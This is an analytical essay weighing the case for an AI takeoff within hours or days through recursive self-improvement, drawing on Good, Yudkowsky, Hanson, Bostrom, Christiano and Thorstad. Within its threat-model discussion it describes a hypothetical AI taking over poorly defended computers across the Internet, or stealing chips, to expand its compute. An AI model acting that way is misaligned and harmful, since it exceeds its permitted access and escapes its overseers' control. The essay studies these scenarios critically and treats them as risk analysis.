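# The case against an AI takeoff in hours or days through recursive self-improvement

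## What is the claim that an AI could improve itself within hours or days?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps to build a more capable one, which then helps to build the next. AI companies already use their own models for part of this work. Some writers on AI risk have made the much stronger claim that the loop, running in one place, could take a machine from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks, days or even hours, before the rest of the world could react. This event is nicknamed "foom".

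No such takeoff has happened. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes, "We are not there yet." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that such a system could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The dispute over foom is therefore about a future event, and much of it depends on what exactly people expect to happen and from which moment they start timing it.

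### Where the hours and days came from

The argument that AI could repeatedly improve itself is older than the claim that it could do so within hours or days. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included that condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological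 Singularity* (1993), but some later quotations omit it.

Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, but his famous passage gives no duration for the explosion itself. Although the word "explosion" suggests speed, his premises don't imply any particular rate of improvement. A machine that needed twenty years to design a successor one per cent better than itself would satisfy all of them. Vinge was barely more definite. He expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years, and still smarter machines "shortly thereafter".

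On 1 December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, predicted that AI development would at some point produce a "fast, local increase in capability". He made the prediction while debating the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He defined fast as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He used "foom" to mean an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. His example was full-scale molecular nanotechnology (machinery at the scale of single molecules), which the AI might develop by ordering custom proteins over the Internet with a seventy-two-hour turnaround.

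"Local" meant that the jump would happen in one AI rather than across the whole economy. Hanson objected mainly to that word. Yudkowsky wrote that most other people who rejected the scenario objected to "fast". This report is about their objection. In 2011, an editor of the wiki page on the AI-Foom debate explained "foom" as shorthand for an intelligence explosion with a hard, or very quick, takeoff. The word is not an acronym.

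Yudkowsky presented himself as following Good, and his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with Good's 1965 paragraph. But that paragraph does not establish a timescale of weeks or hours, so that timescale needs a separate argument.

Most later writers use vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In the book, the takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends when the machine reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length because it affects what people could still do in the meantime.

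| Takeoff | Length | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond plans already in place |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with existing systems, with little time to analyse or to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try approaches one after another, train experts, negotiate treaties |

Bostrom granted that no change of this size had ever come so quickly. The nearest parallels, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, took at least decades. He still judged a slow takeoff improbable. But his case against a takeoff over decades doesn't show that one would happen in hours, because a takeoff of two years would also be consistent with it. His categories also don't quite match Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of foom, which includes a takeoff of three weeks. That length falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories.

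*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the length of the process on Yudkowsky's view at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Bostrom marked a point he called the crossover, after which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. Someone who starts counting there might report a takeoff of days, while someone who starts when AI first matches a human researcher might report three years, and both could be describing the same events. The claim in dispute is that AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in weeks at most.

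### Timeline and takeoff speed

People who argue about foom often end up arguing about how soon advanced AI will come, which is a separate question. The timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a given level, and the takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after that.

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both expect AI to reach roughly human level in 2036. Ada thinks it will be far beyond any human, and beyond all of humanity together, ten days later. Ben thinks this will take until 2050. They agree on the timeline to human-level AI, but their estimates of how long the takeoff will last differ by a factor of about five hundred. If AI tools then prove more useful to researchers than either expected, both might move their date for human-level AI from 2036 to 2031. That would be serious news for both of them because it leaves five fewer years to prepare, but they would still disagree about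 whether the takeoff will last ten days or fourteen years.

The date Good predicted for his machine passed without the machine being built. That counts against his timeline, but it isn't evidence about how fast an explosion would run once it began. Bostrom also separated timing from speed. Someone can expect a very long wait before human-level AI, or have no view on the wait, and still believe that AI will improve very rapidly afterwards.

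### How developers make a present-day model

In the 2008 picture of self-improvement, a program edits itself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm for its own memory, so it can swap in the new version and think better from then on. He described this as "rewriting your own source code in RAM" (the computer's working memory). A program designed to start this process is called a seed AI. Seed AIs are still hypothetical, and nobody has built one that improved itself very far.

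The source code of a 2020s AI model defines a large network of simple arithmetic operations and a procedure for training it, but most of what the model can do is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that the network uses in its arithmetic. The weights start out random, and a training run adjusts them automatically. Computers feed the network a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and change the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further, for instance on sample answers and on programming tasks where software can check the result.

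All this takes a great deal of computing power, which researchers call "compute". A large run can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Improving an AI also takes experiments, because researchers can seldom predict from theory whether a change to the network, the data or the training procedure will help. They have to test it by training smaller models, and what works in a small model may fail in a large one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes much of the work as painstaking and repetitive: adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing what the models produce, and finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. Those tests use the same kind of chips as the large training runs.

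If such a model rewrote its own source code, it could improve the software around the weights, such as the program that passes text to the model and operates its tools, and it would benefit at once. It could also design a better network, but the old weights are specific to the old network, so someone would generally have to train new ones before the design was useful. Nobody knows how to edit the weights directly on the scale required, as a programmer edits a line of code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a set of instructions.

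For this reason, recursive self-improvement today mostly means a model helping to make its successor. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes from a Harvard course on AI safety, lists three ways in which models take part in their own development: optimising network designs, generating training data and automating research. All three involve experiments or training, which take time, and none requires a program to rewrite itself while it runs. How much time they take is an open question, and any answer should consider Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments that self-improvement could be fast.

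### Three claims inside one

Foom combines the claims that AI speeds up AI research, that each speed-up leads to further speed-ups, and that the whole process takes days. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the next.

AI can speed up research without causing runaway progress. If AI assistance doubled the pace of progress and the pace then held steady, ten years of work would take five. Good software tools have helped engineers in this way for decades. There is now evidence of a speed-up of about this size at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal research and reported in November 2026 that its models' benchmark scores had been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,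 METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, while human researchers remained in control of the process. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. A doubled pace over a year is a large effect, but the only view of foom it rules out is that AI is useless to AI researchers.

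The speed-up compounds only if each model helps more than the last one did. Luisa Rodriguez describes the mechanism in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, and the one after it arrives even sooner.

Even this can take years. Imagine that the first successor takes twelve months to produce and that every later one takes three quarters as long as the one before it: twelve months, then nine, then six and three quarters, and so on. However many rounds there are, the total never exceeds

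12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

If each successor also improves on its predecessor by the same factor, capability grows faster than exponentially. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, and it takes four years, though a real loop would run into some limit before the rounds became infinitely short. For the same sequence to fit into one week, the first round would have to take 42 hours. Whether a takeoff happens in days therefore depends as much on the length of the first round as on the feedback.

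Several prominent believers in an intelligence explosion expect it to happen on this longer timescale. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, considers a century of technological progress in a few years. Either would be among the most drastic events in history, but neither depends on an overnight jump, so refuting a takeoff in hours or days would not refute these forecasts.

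Critics of foom reply that scientific and engineering projects take longer than hours or days. For this reason, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* rejects a leap from clearly below human level to obviously above it in that time. These critics still expect AI that does AI research to speed up progress, which could bring advanced systems forward by years or decades. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* allows for several years of progress at double the pace once AI matches the best human researchers, with no explosion at that stage.

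## Why did its proponents expect improvement to be so fast?

Yudkowsky's case begins with how good designs have come about so far. He set this out in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* in June 2008, a few months before the main debate with Hanson. He defined an optimisation process as anything that reliably finds the rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Randomly shuffled car parts would almost certainly not form something that drives, so a car is evidence of an effective search process. Natural selection is one such process and human thought is another.

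Natural selection and human scientists both improve what they produce but hardly improve themselves. Natural selection has produced cats and butterflies, but its procedure (mutate, reproduce, select) has changed only rarely, such as with the arrival of cells, DNA and sex. Scientists build on earlier science, but they do it with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky described the process that does the improving as a "protected" level. Even the person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rewire his own brain to follow it.

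The speed of improvement depends heavily on the quality of the optimiser. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. A seed AI would be able to improve the part of itself that does the designing, then use the improved version to find the next improvement. Yudkowsky refused to extend graphs of past progress into the future because they show what roughly constant brains achieved with a growing stock of knowledge, whereas a self-improving AI's "brain" would be growing too. He didn't think every self-rewriting program would take off, since a weak one would achieve nothing, "like telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain".

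Hanson answered by checking the theory against history (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky). If changes to the optimiser matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with them. But farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by about as much as the arrival of humans did, and Hanson doubted that writing had caused farming or that scientific thinking had caused industry. He added that a system able to change its own design may lack the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky replied that he had not intended such a direct prediction and that the matter was more complicated. Hanson's test is rough because there are so few jumps to compare. His point about wisdom is harder to answer, because the argument for fast improvement requires an AI that is good at redesigning AIs as well as free to do so.

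### Fizzle or explode

In his post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky explained the effect of closing the loop with a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year gives its owner $100 over ten years if she spends the interest. If she buys more bonds with it, the interest earns interest and her money grows exponentially. The next day, in *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote the two cases as

y = mt and dy/dt = my,

where y is the total return, t is time and m is a constant. The solution of the second equation is the exponential curve y = e^(mt).

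A self-improving AI would contain a chain of such loops, since better algorithms would produce knowledge faster, and some of that knowledge would be about how to find better algorithms. Yudkowsky expected that either each improvement would be too small to bring about the next and the process would peter out, or the improvements would cascade and the AI would "go FOOM". He thought anything in between would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

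Yudkowsky discussed two real cases in which self-improvement stalled. An optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine code, can compile itself and might then run 50 per cent faster, but a second pass gains nothing. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, changed some of the rules it used to find new rules, made a few further changes with their help, and then got stuck. Yudkowsky attributed both failures to the programs being far worse at design than the people who wrote them. He expected the decisive change to come when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

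In September 2021 Yudkowsky restated this threshold in terms of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the first modern computers. He thought that von Neumann would very likely be able to climb to superintelligence if he had access to his own source code, could run some of his thoughts at very high speed and could try out altered copies of himself. Less gifted people might manage it too, and so might an AI duller than a human if its parts were easier to test separately. He had no doubt that a mind well above von Neumann's level could do it. The restatement makes the claim about ability much more concrete, but Yudkowsky didn't include how long von Neumann would need.

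The step from "fizzle or explode" to "never or within weeks" is the weakest part of the 2008 argument. Yudkowsky's own equation, dy/dt = my, produces steady exponential growth for any positive m. If m is 7 per cent a year, y doubles every ten years, and if m is 7 per cent an hour, it doubles every ten hours. Neither value requires a delicate balance. Growth stays exactly exponential only if returns stay exactly proportional to what has gone before, but growth slightly slower or faster than exponential can also continue for decades.

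Phil Goetz, one of Yudkowsky's readers, objected that someone who declines to give numbers can't say that foom might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that a person can estimate the size of a keyhole without predicting the path of the object that has to pass through it. Astronomers do this when they work out how small a region of space an asteroid must cross to hit the Earth later. On this reading, he was claiming only that an AI is unlikely to improve at a pace people would find familiar, because most possible paces are far slower or far faster.

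This is a better argument, though the keyhole may not be that small. A month is about 730 times as long as an hour, and a century is 1,200 times as long as a month, so the range from a month to a century is proportionally slightly wider than the range from an hour to a month. The initial pace isn't arbitrary either. As Goetz also pointed out, people will do the work at first, possibly for many years, and at human speed. Yudkowsky himself believed that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively, so it is difficult to derive a figure like "weeks or hours" from the argument.

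Some of his other reasons for expecting speed don't depend on recursion. One is what Bostrom and others call an overhang, a stock of unused hardware or data that a new algorithm could exploit at once. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or rents more. Yudkowsky wrote that the brains of human ancestors grew fivefold in about five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

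He guessed that, for an AI of middling sophistication, 10,000 times the computing power might make improvement only ten times as fast. Work that would have taken fifty years would then take five, which is a great acceleration but still isn't foom. His argument for going faster again relied on recursion. Every later improvement would run on all the new hardware, so it would have a larger effect than before and be more likely to lead to another.

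### Returns on reinvested thinking

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast the question as one about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. How fast it improves depends on the return on this reinvestment.

He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number in a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The paper describes three analogous possibilities for AI.

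If returns are poor, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that w units of work yield only log(w) units of improvement, as in many search problems where each step forward requires ten times the effort of the last. A thousand units of work then yield 3 units of improvement, and adding those 3 units to the work raises the improvement only to about 3.001. If returns are slightly better than break-even, as they seem to be in the world economy, AI gradually speeds up growth for everyone. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the economy to double every one to twelve months. If returns are far above break-even and come quickly, one AI outpaces the rest of the world.

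The speed of self-improvement would depend on how soon an AI could reinvest each gain, as well as on the gain's size. Fermi's reactor shows the effect of delay. It had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay, which slowed the growth, but without them the reaction would have died out. A reactor with the same k from undelayed neutrons alone would have doubled its count every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky said that he did not intend an argument by analogy, but he borrowed the term "prompt critical" for an AI that could reinvest its gains at once, by rewriting software or acquiring existing servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

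His evidence for high returns came mainly from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as would be expected if better brains were exponentially harder to find. Human intelligence also did not require an enormous brain. Ours is about three times the size expected of a primate with our body, and our prefrontal cortex about six times. Natural selection produced these gains without foresight, so an intelligent designer ought to do better.

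Yudkowsky called the short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It assumes that natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant force, but in 2008 he had allowed that the force might have increased in the last few million years, perhaps because people preferred clever mates. If so, the later steps took more selection, though not more time. The evolutionary record also stops at the human brain, so it provides no direct evidence about higher levels of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that it would be a strange coincidence if the easy gains ran out just at the human level. That is a fair reason to expect AI to get well past us, but it doesn't show how fast AI would improve after that.

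The same paper has a thought experiment about speed, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes. Computer chips used to double in density about every eighteen months, with human engineers doing the research. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in 20.9 hours. They presumably wouldn't still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips, which counts against treating a historical growth rate as a law of nature. If chip design required only thinking, the eighteen months would shrink to about 47 seconds. But engineers also have to make and test the chips, and faster thinking does much less to shorten that.

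### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the whole matter into one line in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise sharply once the AI was doing most of the work. He also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low near human level. For instance, a single missing insight might be all that held back an otherwise capable system, and a machine that had just learned to read well could then read a whole library.

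Suppose that an AI has a capability of 10 points, and that each extra point takes 10 units of effort. Human researchers who put in 10 units a year will improve it by one point a year. If the AI takes over the research and supplies one unit of effort a year for each point it has, it will also start at one point a year. Its pace after that depends on recalcitrance, which is how much effort each further point takes.

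| Each time capability doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| stays the same | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| doubles | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |

If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, the doublings come faster and faster, and together they never take more than ten years. This length also depends on the starting pace. To fit the explosion into a week, the AI would have to start about 520 times as fast, and nothing in the formula implies that it would. People can try to measure, as economists do for other fields, whether real research gets easier or harder as AI improves.

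### Humans and other apes

One argument for a sudden jump compares humans with other primates. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If intelligence works like this, AI might go through several improvements with little effect before one no larger than the others transforms the world.

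In 2008 Yudkowsky considered this only slightly suggestive. The human and chimpanzee lines had been separate for millions of years, long enough for many adaptations to build on each other, so there may have been no single decisive change. He preferred to picture our ancestors falling up a flight of stairs, with each step making the next more likely.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore go unused for a long time. These abilities improved rapidly once they began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce. The post compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department, then sees sales leap overnight when it opens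 one. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful all along, so they should pick up easy gains as they appear, leaving fewer to arrive in one jump.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality. The blog's author was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should not be given much weight.

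Christiano seems to have the stronger argument. His reply works best for abilities that developers can test and train for, such as programming, and less well for any that they don't think to measure, so surprises remain possible. But it removes the main reason to treat the human case as a forecast. Even without his reply, the comparison with human evolution wouldn't imply a takeoff in days. The human line took about seven million years to separate from the chimpanzees. If we scale the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since the 1950s, a comparison that the blog itself calls forced, seven million years corresponds to about one year.

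Christiano also argued that developers will build systems with only a modest ability to improve themselves before they build one that does it very well. By the time the better system arrives, the modest ones will already have sped up research and used up some of the easy gains. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third, but he counted a takeoff as fast if the world economy doubled within one year before it had completed any four-year doubling. A takeoff could meet that test and last far longer than a few weeks.

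### What hours or days would also require

The argument needs three more premises to get from the ten-year explosion in the top row of the table to one that lasts hours or days. To put numbers on them, suppose that an AI far beyond human ability needs to do a thousand times as much useful thinking as a human-level AI.

- Software alone has to supply most of the gain. Nobody can build a chip factory in a week, so the AI must make do with chips that already exist, including any that it rents or steals. If it can get hold of ten times as many, better algorithms must still make each chip a hundred times as productive.
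- Returns must not diminish too fast along the way. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. If each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, while the AI's research output only doubles, the process slows down with every step.
- Each round must be very short. Ten doublings in a week leave about 17 hours for each, and ten in a day leave less than two and a half. In that time the AI has to find an improvement, check that it works and start running the improved version. If the improvement requires a new training run of several months, even excellent returns will not produce a takeoff in days.

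## Is the claim risk analysis or speculation?

Engineers who assess the risk that a dam will fail start with a mechanism, such as a flood that runs over the top and washes away the downstream side. They estimate the quantities that matter, including the size of the flood and how much water the spillway can carry, and use records of past floods to work out how often this is likely to happen. They also make predictions that could prove wrong, such as how high the water will rise after a given amount of rain. Engineers can do all this for a dam that has never failed, so a claim about foom can be risk analysis even though foom has never happened. Whether the claim is risk analysis or speculation depends on how much of this work foom's proponents had done by 2014.

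They had described a mechanism, at least in outline. In a post dated 3 December 2008, which he and Hanson later republished, Yudkowsky listed ways he thought AI could develop. In the one he feared most, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand how intelligence works, and then quickly becomes far more intelligent than humans. In another, the mind can't usefully modify itself, and its developers raise it fairly smoothly to average human ability. But in the list he doesn't explain what the AI would change in itself, or how it would know that a change was an improvement.

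The quantities were vaguer, and after four weeks of debate Hanson and Yudkowsky still had no shared estimate of how large the jump in capability was supposed to be. Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability, measured by something like economic output, to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (twenty factors of ten) in about a week. He reasoned that since there are nearly ten billion people, an AI that could take over the world would have to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and it would start out far less capable than a person. Yudkowsky answered that the figure didn't sound right. He expected it to take some years to bring an AI to a critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. To fit into a week, Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude would require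 capability to double every two and a half hours, and Yudkowsky's two to six would require a doubling every eight to twenty-five hours.

Yudkowsky calculated that a processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10^15 sequential steps in a week, and he suggested that the claim would sound less shocking in those terms. Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. His objection was fair, because the calculation shows how many steps fit into a week, but nobody knew how many it would take to turn a human-level AI into a far better one. Yudkowsky was confident that there would be a jump, but he wrote that "the core argument does not require one-week speed" and that a foom lasting two years would serve as well.

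Bostrom put dates into a model, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Suppose that human researchers alone would double an AI's capability every 18 months. The AI then joins in, at first contributing as much as they do and later contributing more in proportion to its capability. Bostrom's figures correspond to the equation

dI/dt = cI(1 + I),

where I is capability (1 at the start), t is time in months and c is ln 2 ÷ 18, or about 0.0385. Capability doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and then goes to infinity. By Bostrom's own classification, this is a moderate takeoff. The end of it is very fast, though: the gain from a hundred times the starting level to a thousand times takes about a week. A real AI would get onto that part of the curve only if improvement kept getting easier as its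 capability rose, which the model assumes.

Yudkowsky also named some outcomes that shouldn't happen if he was right. A self-modifying AI shouldn't climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Nor should developers be able to push an AI smoothly past that level without it gaining insight into its own workings and taking off. These predictions are falsifiable, but nobody can test them until AI is about as generally capable as a very smart human.

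The smooth path up to average human ability is easier to check. Yudkowsky considered this path less likely and wrote that seeing it would count against him "to some degree". Large language models have followed it fairly closely. Developers have trained each generation on vast amounts of hardware, and METR found that human researchers at Anthropic still controlled the process in 2026. This is some evidence against the picture he gave in 2008, although a takeoff could still begin later.

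### Untested abstractions

Hanson's main complaint was that theories are "way too easy" to invent, so people should test a new one on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones. He likewise advised companies trying prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to start with many questions that would soon have answers. He thought Yudkowsky was instead asking people to trust new abstractions that had no record of success.

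Hanson had already proposed a familiar case, an imaginary company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually, suddenly takes over most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 he proposed that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

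Yudkowsky attributed the failure of Engelbart's team mainly to how slowly its output fed back into its own work. A better mouse did not improve the brains of the people designing the next one. Engelbart's case is therefore a weak test of a system that redesigns its own thinking, though it shows that a loop of tools improving tools isn't enough for a rapid takeoff.

Yudkowsky asked Hanson which previously tested abstractions would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer who knew only the Earth's earlier history might not have had enough evidence to predict it. Yudkowsky then argued that past data usually fit several abstractions. For example, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could describe progress per year, per unit of fast-growing investment, or per unit of thinking by engineers whose brains stay the same.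 The record fits all three, but they imply very different rates of progress if the researchers run on the chips they design.

Hanson cited his own paper, which used a standard economic model to study machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that the model included cheaper labour but not minds that think faster than people, and asked whether it was any better tested than his own ideas. Hanson answered that the model's single quantity of labour already included how fast each worker thinks.

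Yudkowsky is right that a trend produced by human researchers may break when the researchers change. This is a good reason not to be confident that progress will continue at its usual pace, but we can't infer the new pace from it. If several abstractions fit the record equally well, the record is no reason to prefer the one that implies a takeoff in days.

In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson still calls this objection his main criticism of AI risk discussions, and he recommends checking abstract claims against concrete examples. One reader replied that respected polymaths ran medicine before the twentieth century and got most things wrong, so approval by scholars is no substitute for data.

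The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection after deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had transformed the field. He described it in *3rd discussion*, a summary of his debate with Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky had not yet checked. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had taken one very powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, and hardly considered how messy it would become in the real world. In Ngo's view, this led Yudkowsky to expect a dramatic jump from very little self-improvement to a great deal, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare.

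Yudkowsky answered that deep learning had shown another way to make AI powerful, but that he had never claimed AI would have to reach human-level generality by improving itself. This is true, since his 2008 list included a path in which developers make the improvements. But he had thought that path less likely, so his abstraction did lead him to expect the wrong route. The intermediate period Ngo had in mind has also arrived, at least in part, because AI now does some AI research under human direction.

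Ngo also argued that a deep theory should help predict things people can already check. He was talking about expected utility theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, but the point applies equally to foom. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans. In his view, people who out of modesty refuse to reason from them end up relying on theories they haven't stated.

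He did make some forecasts when Ngo pressed him. He said he wouldn't be surprised by online companions that could hold impressively humanlike conversations, and these now exist. He expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Companies already sell rides in driverless taxis, so this forecast has failed unless "commercialised" means much more than that. He also didn't think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cellular level without the world ending. None of these forecasts was about how long a takeoff would last, so a takeoff of days is compatible with any of their outcomes.

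### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, by some accounts as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubles every two years. The most common model is therefore hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date, as in Bostrom's equation.

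Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability. Its defenders need strong evidence that such growth will occur, not just that it could, and that it will continue through many factors of ten. Rapid growth often slows. His example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but it is about eight billion.

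Thorstad then examines two arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average human designs nothing important, though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relationship holds through many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. And if Turing could design a computer when others couldn't, perhaps the difference in design ability wasn't small.

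Thorstad accepts that some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance describe real improvements. An AI might well benefit from reading a whole library, but humanity already has the Library of Congress, and the benefits have been limited. To him, the idea of a single missing insight seems to restate the hypothesis without adding evidence for it.

His most damaging criticism is of the assumption that produces explosive growth in Bostrom's model. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, a rate he thought about right for Moore's law combined with better software. If so, each doubling took no more work than the last, even though it added twice as much capability. But the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million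 times as intelligent. Effort wasn't constant either. The research needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Without this assumption, there is no reason to expect capability to grow tenfold in the final week.

Thorstad's general point about the burden of proof is less decisive, because it depends on how improbable accelerating growth seems before anyone considers the arguments. Yudkowsky believed that progress had been as steady as it was because human brains had stayed the same, so he would start from a higher probability. Thorstad's case is also strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude, since he grants that falling research productivity may not be a great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

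### How often technology jumps

One way to choose a starting probability is to count how often other technologies have leapt ahead of their past trends. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected about ninety suggested examples of sudden progress, many of them through Facebook, Quora and personal contacts (AI Impacts, 2019). It then looked for historical data on the most promising ones.

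They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. The researchers called a jump large if it measured at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

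AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Fifteen of the trends had a large jump, and in twelve of the 38 (32 per cent) a large jump was also robust. The researchers regard these figures as a loose upper bound because they chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the large, robust jumps.

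| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
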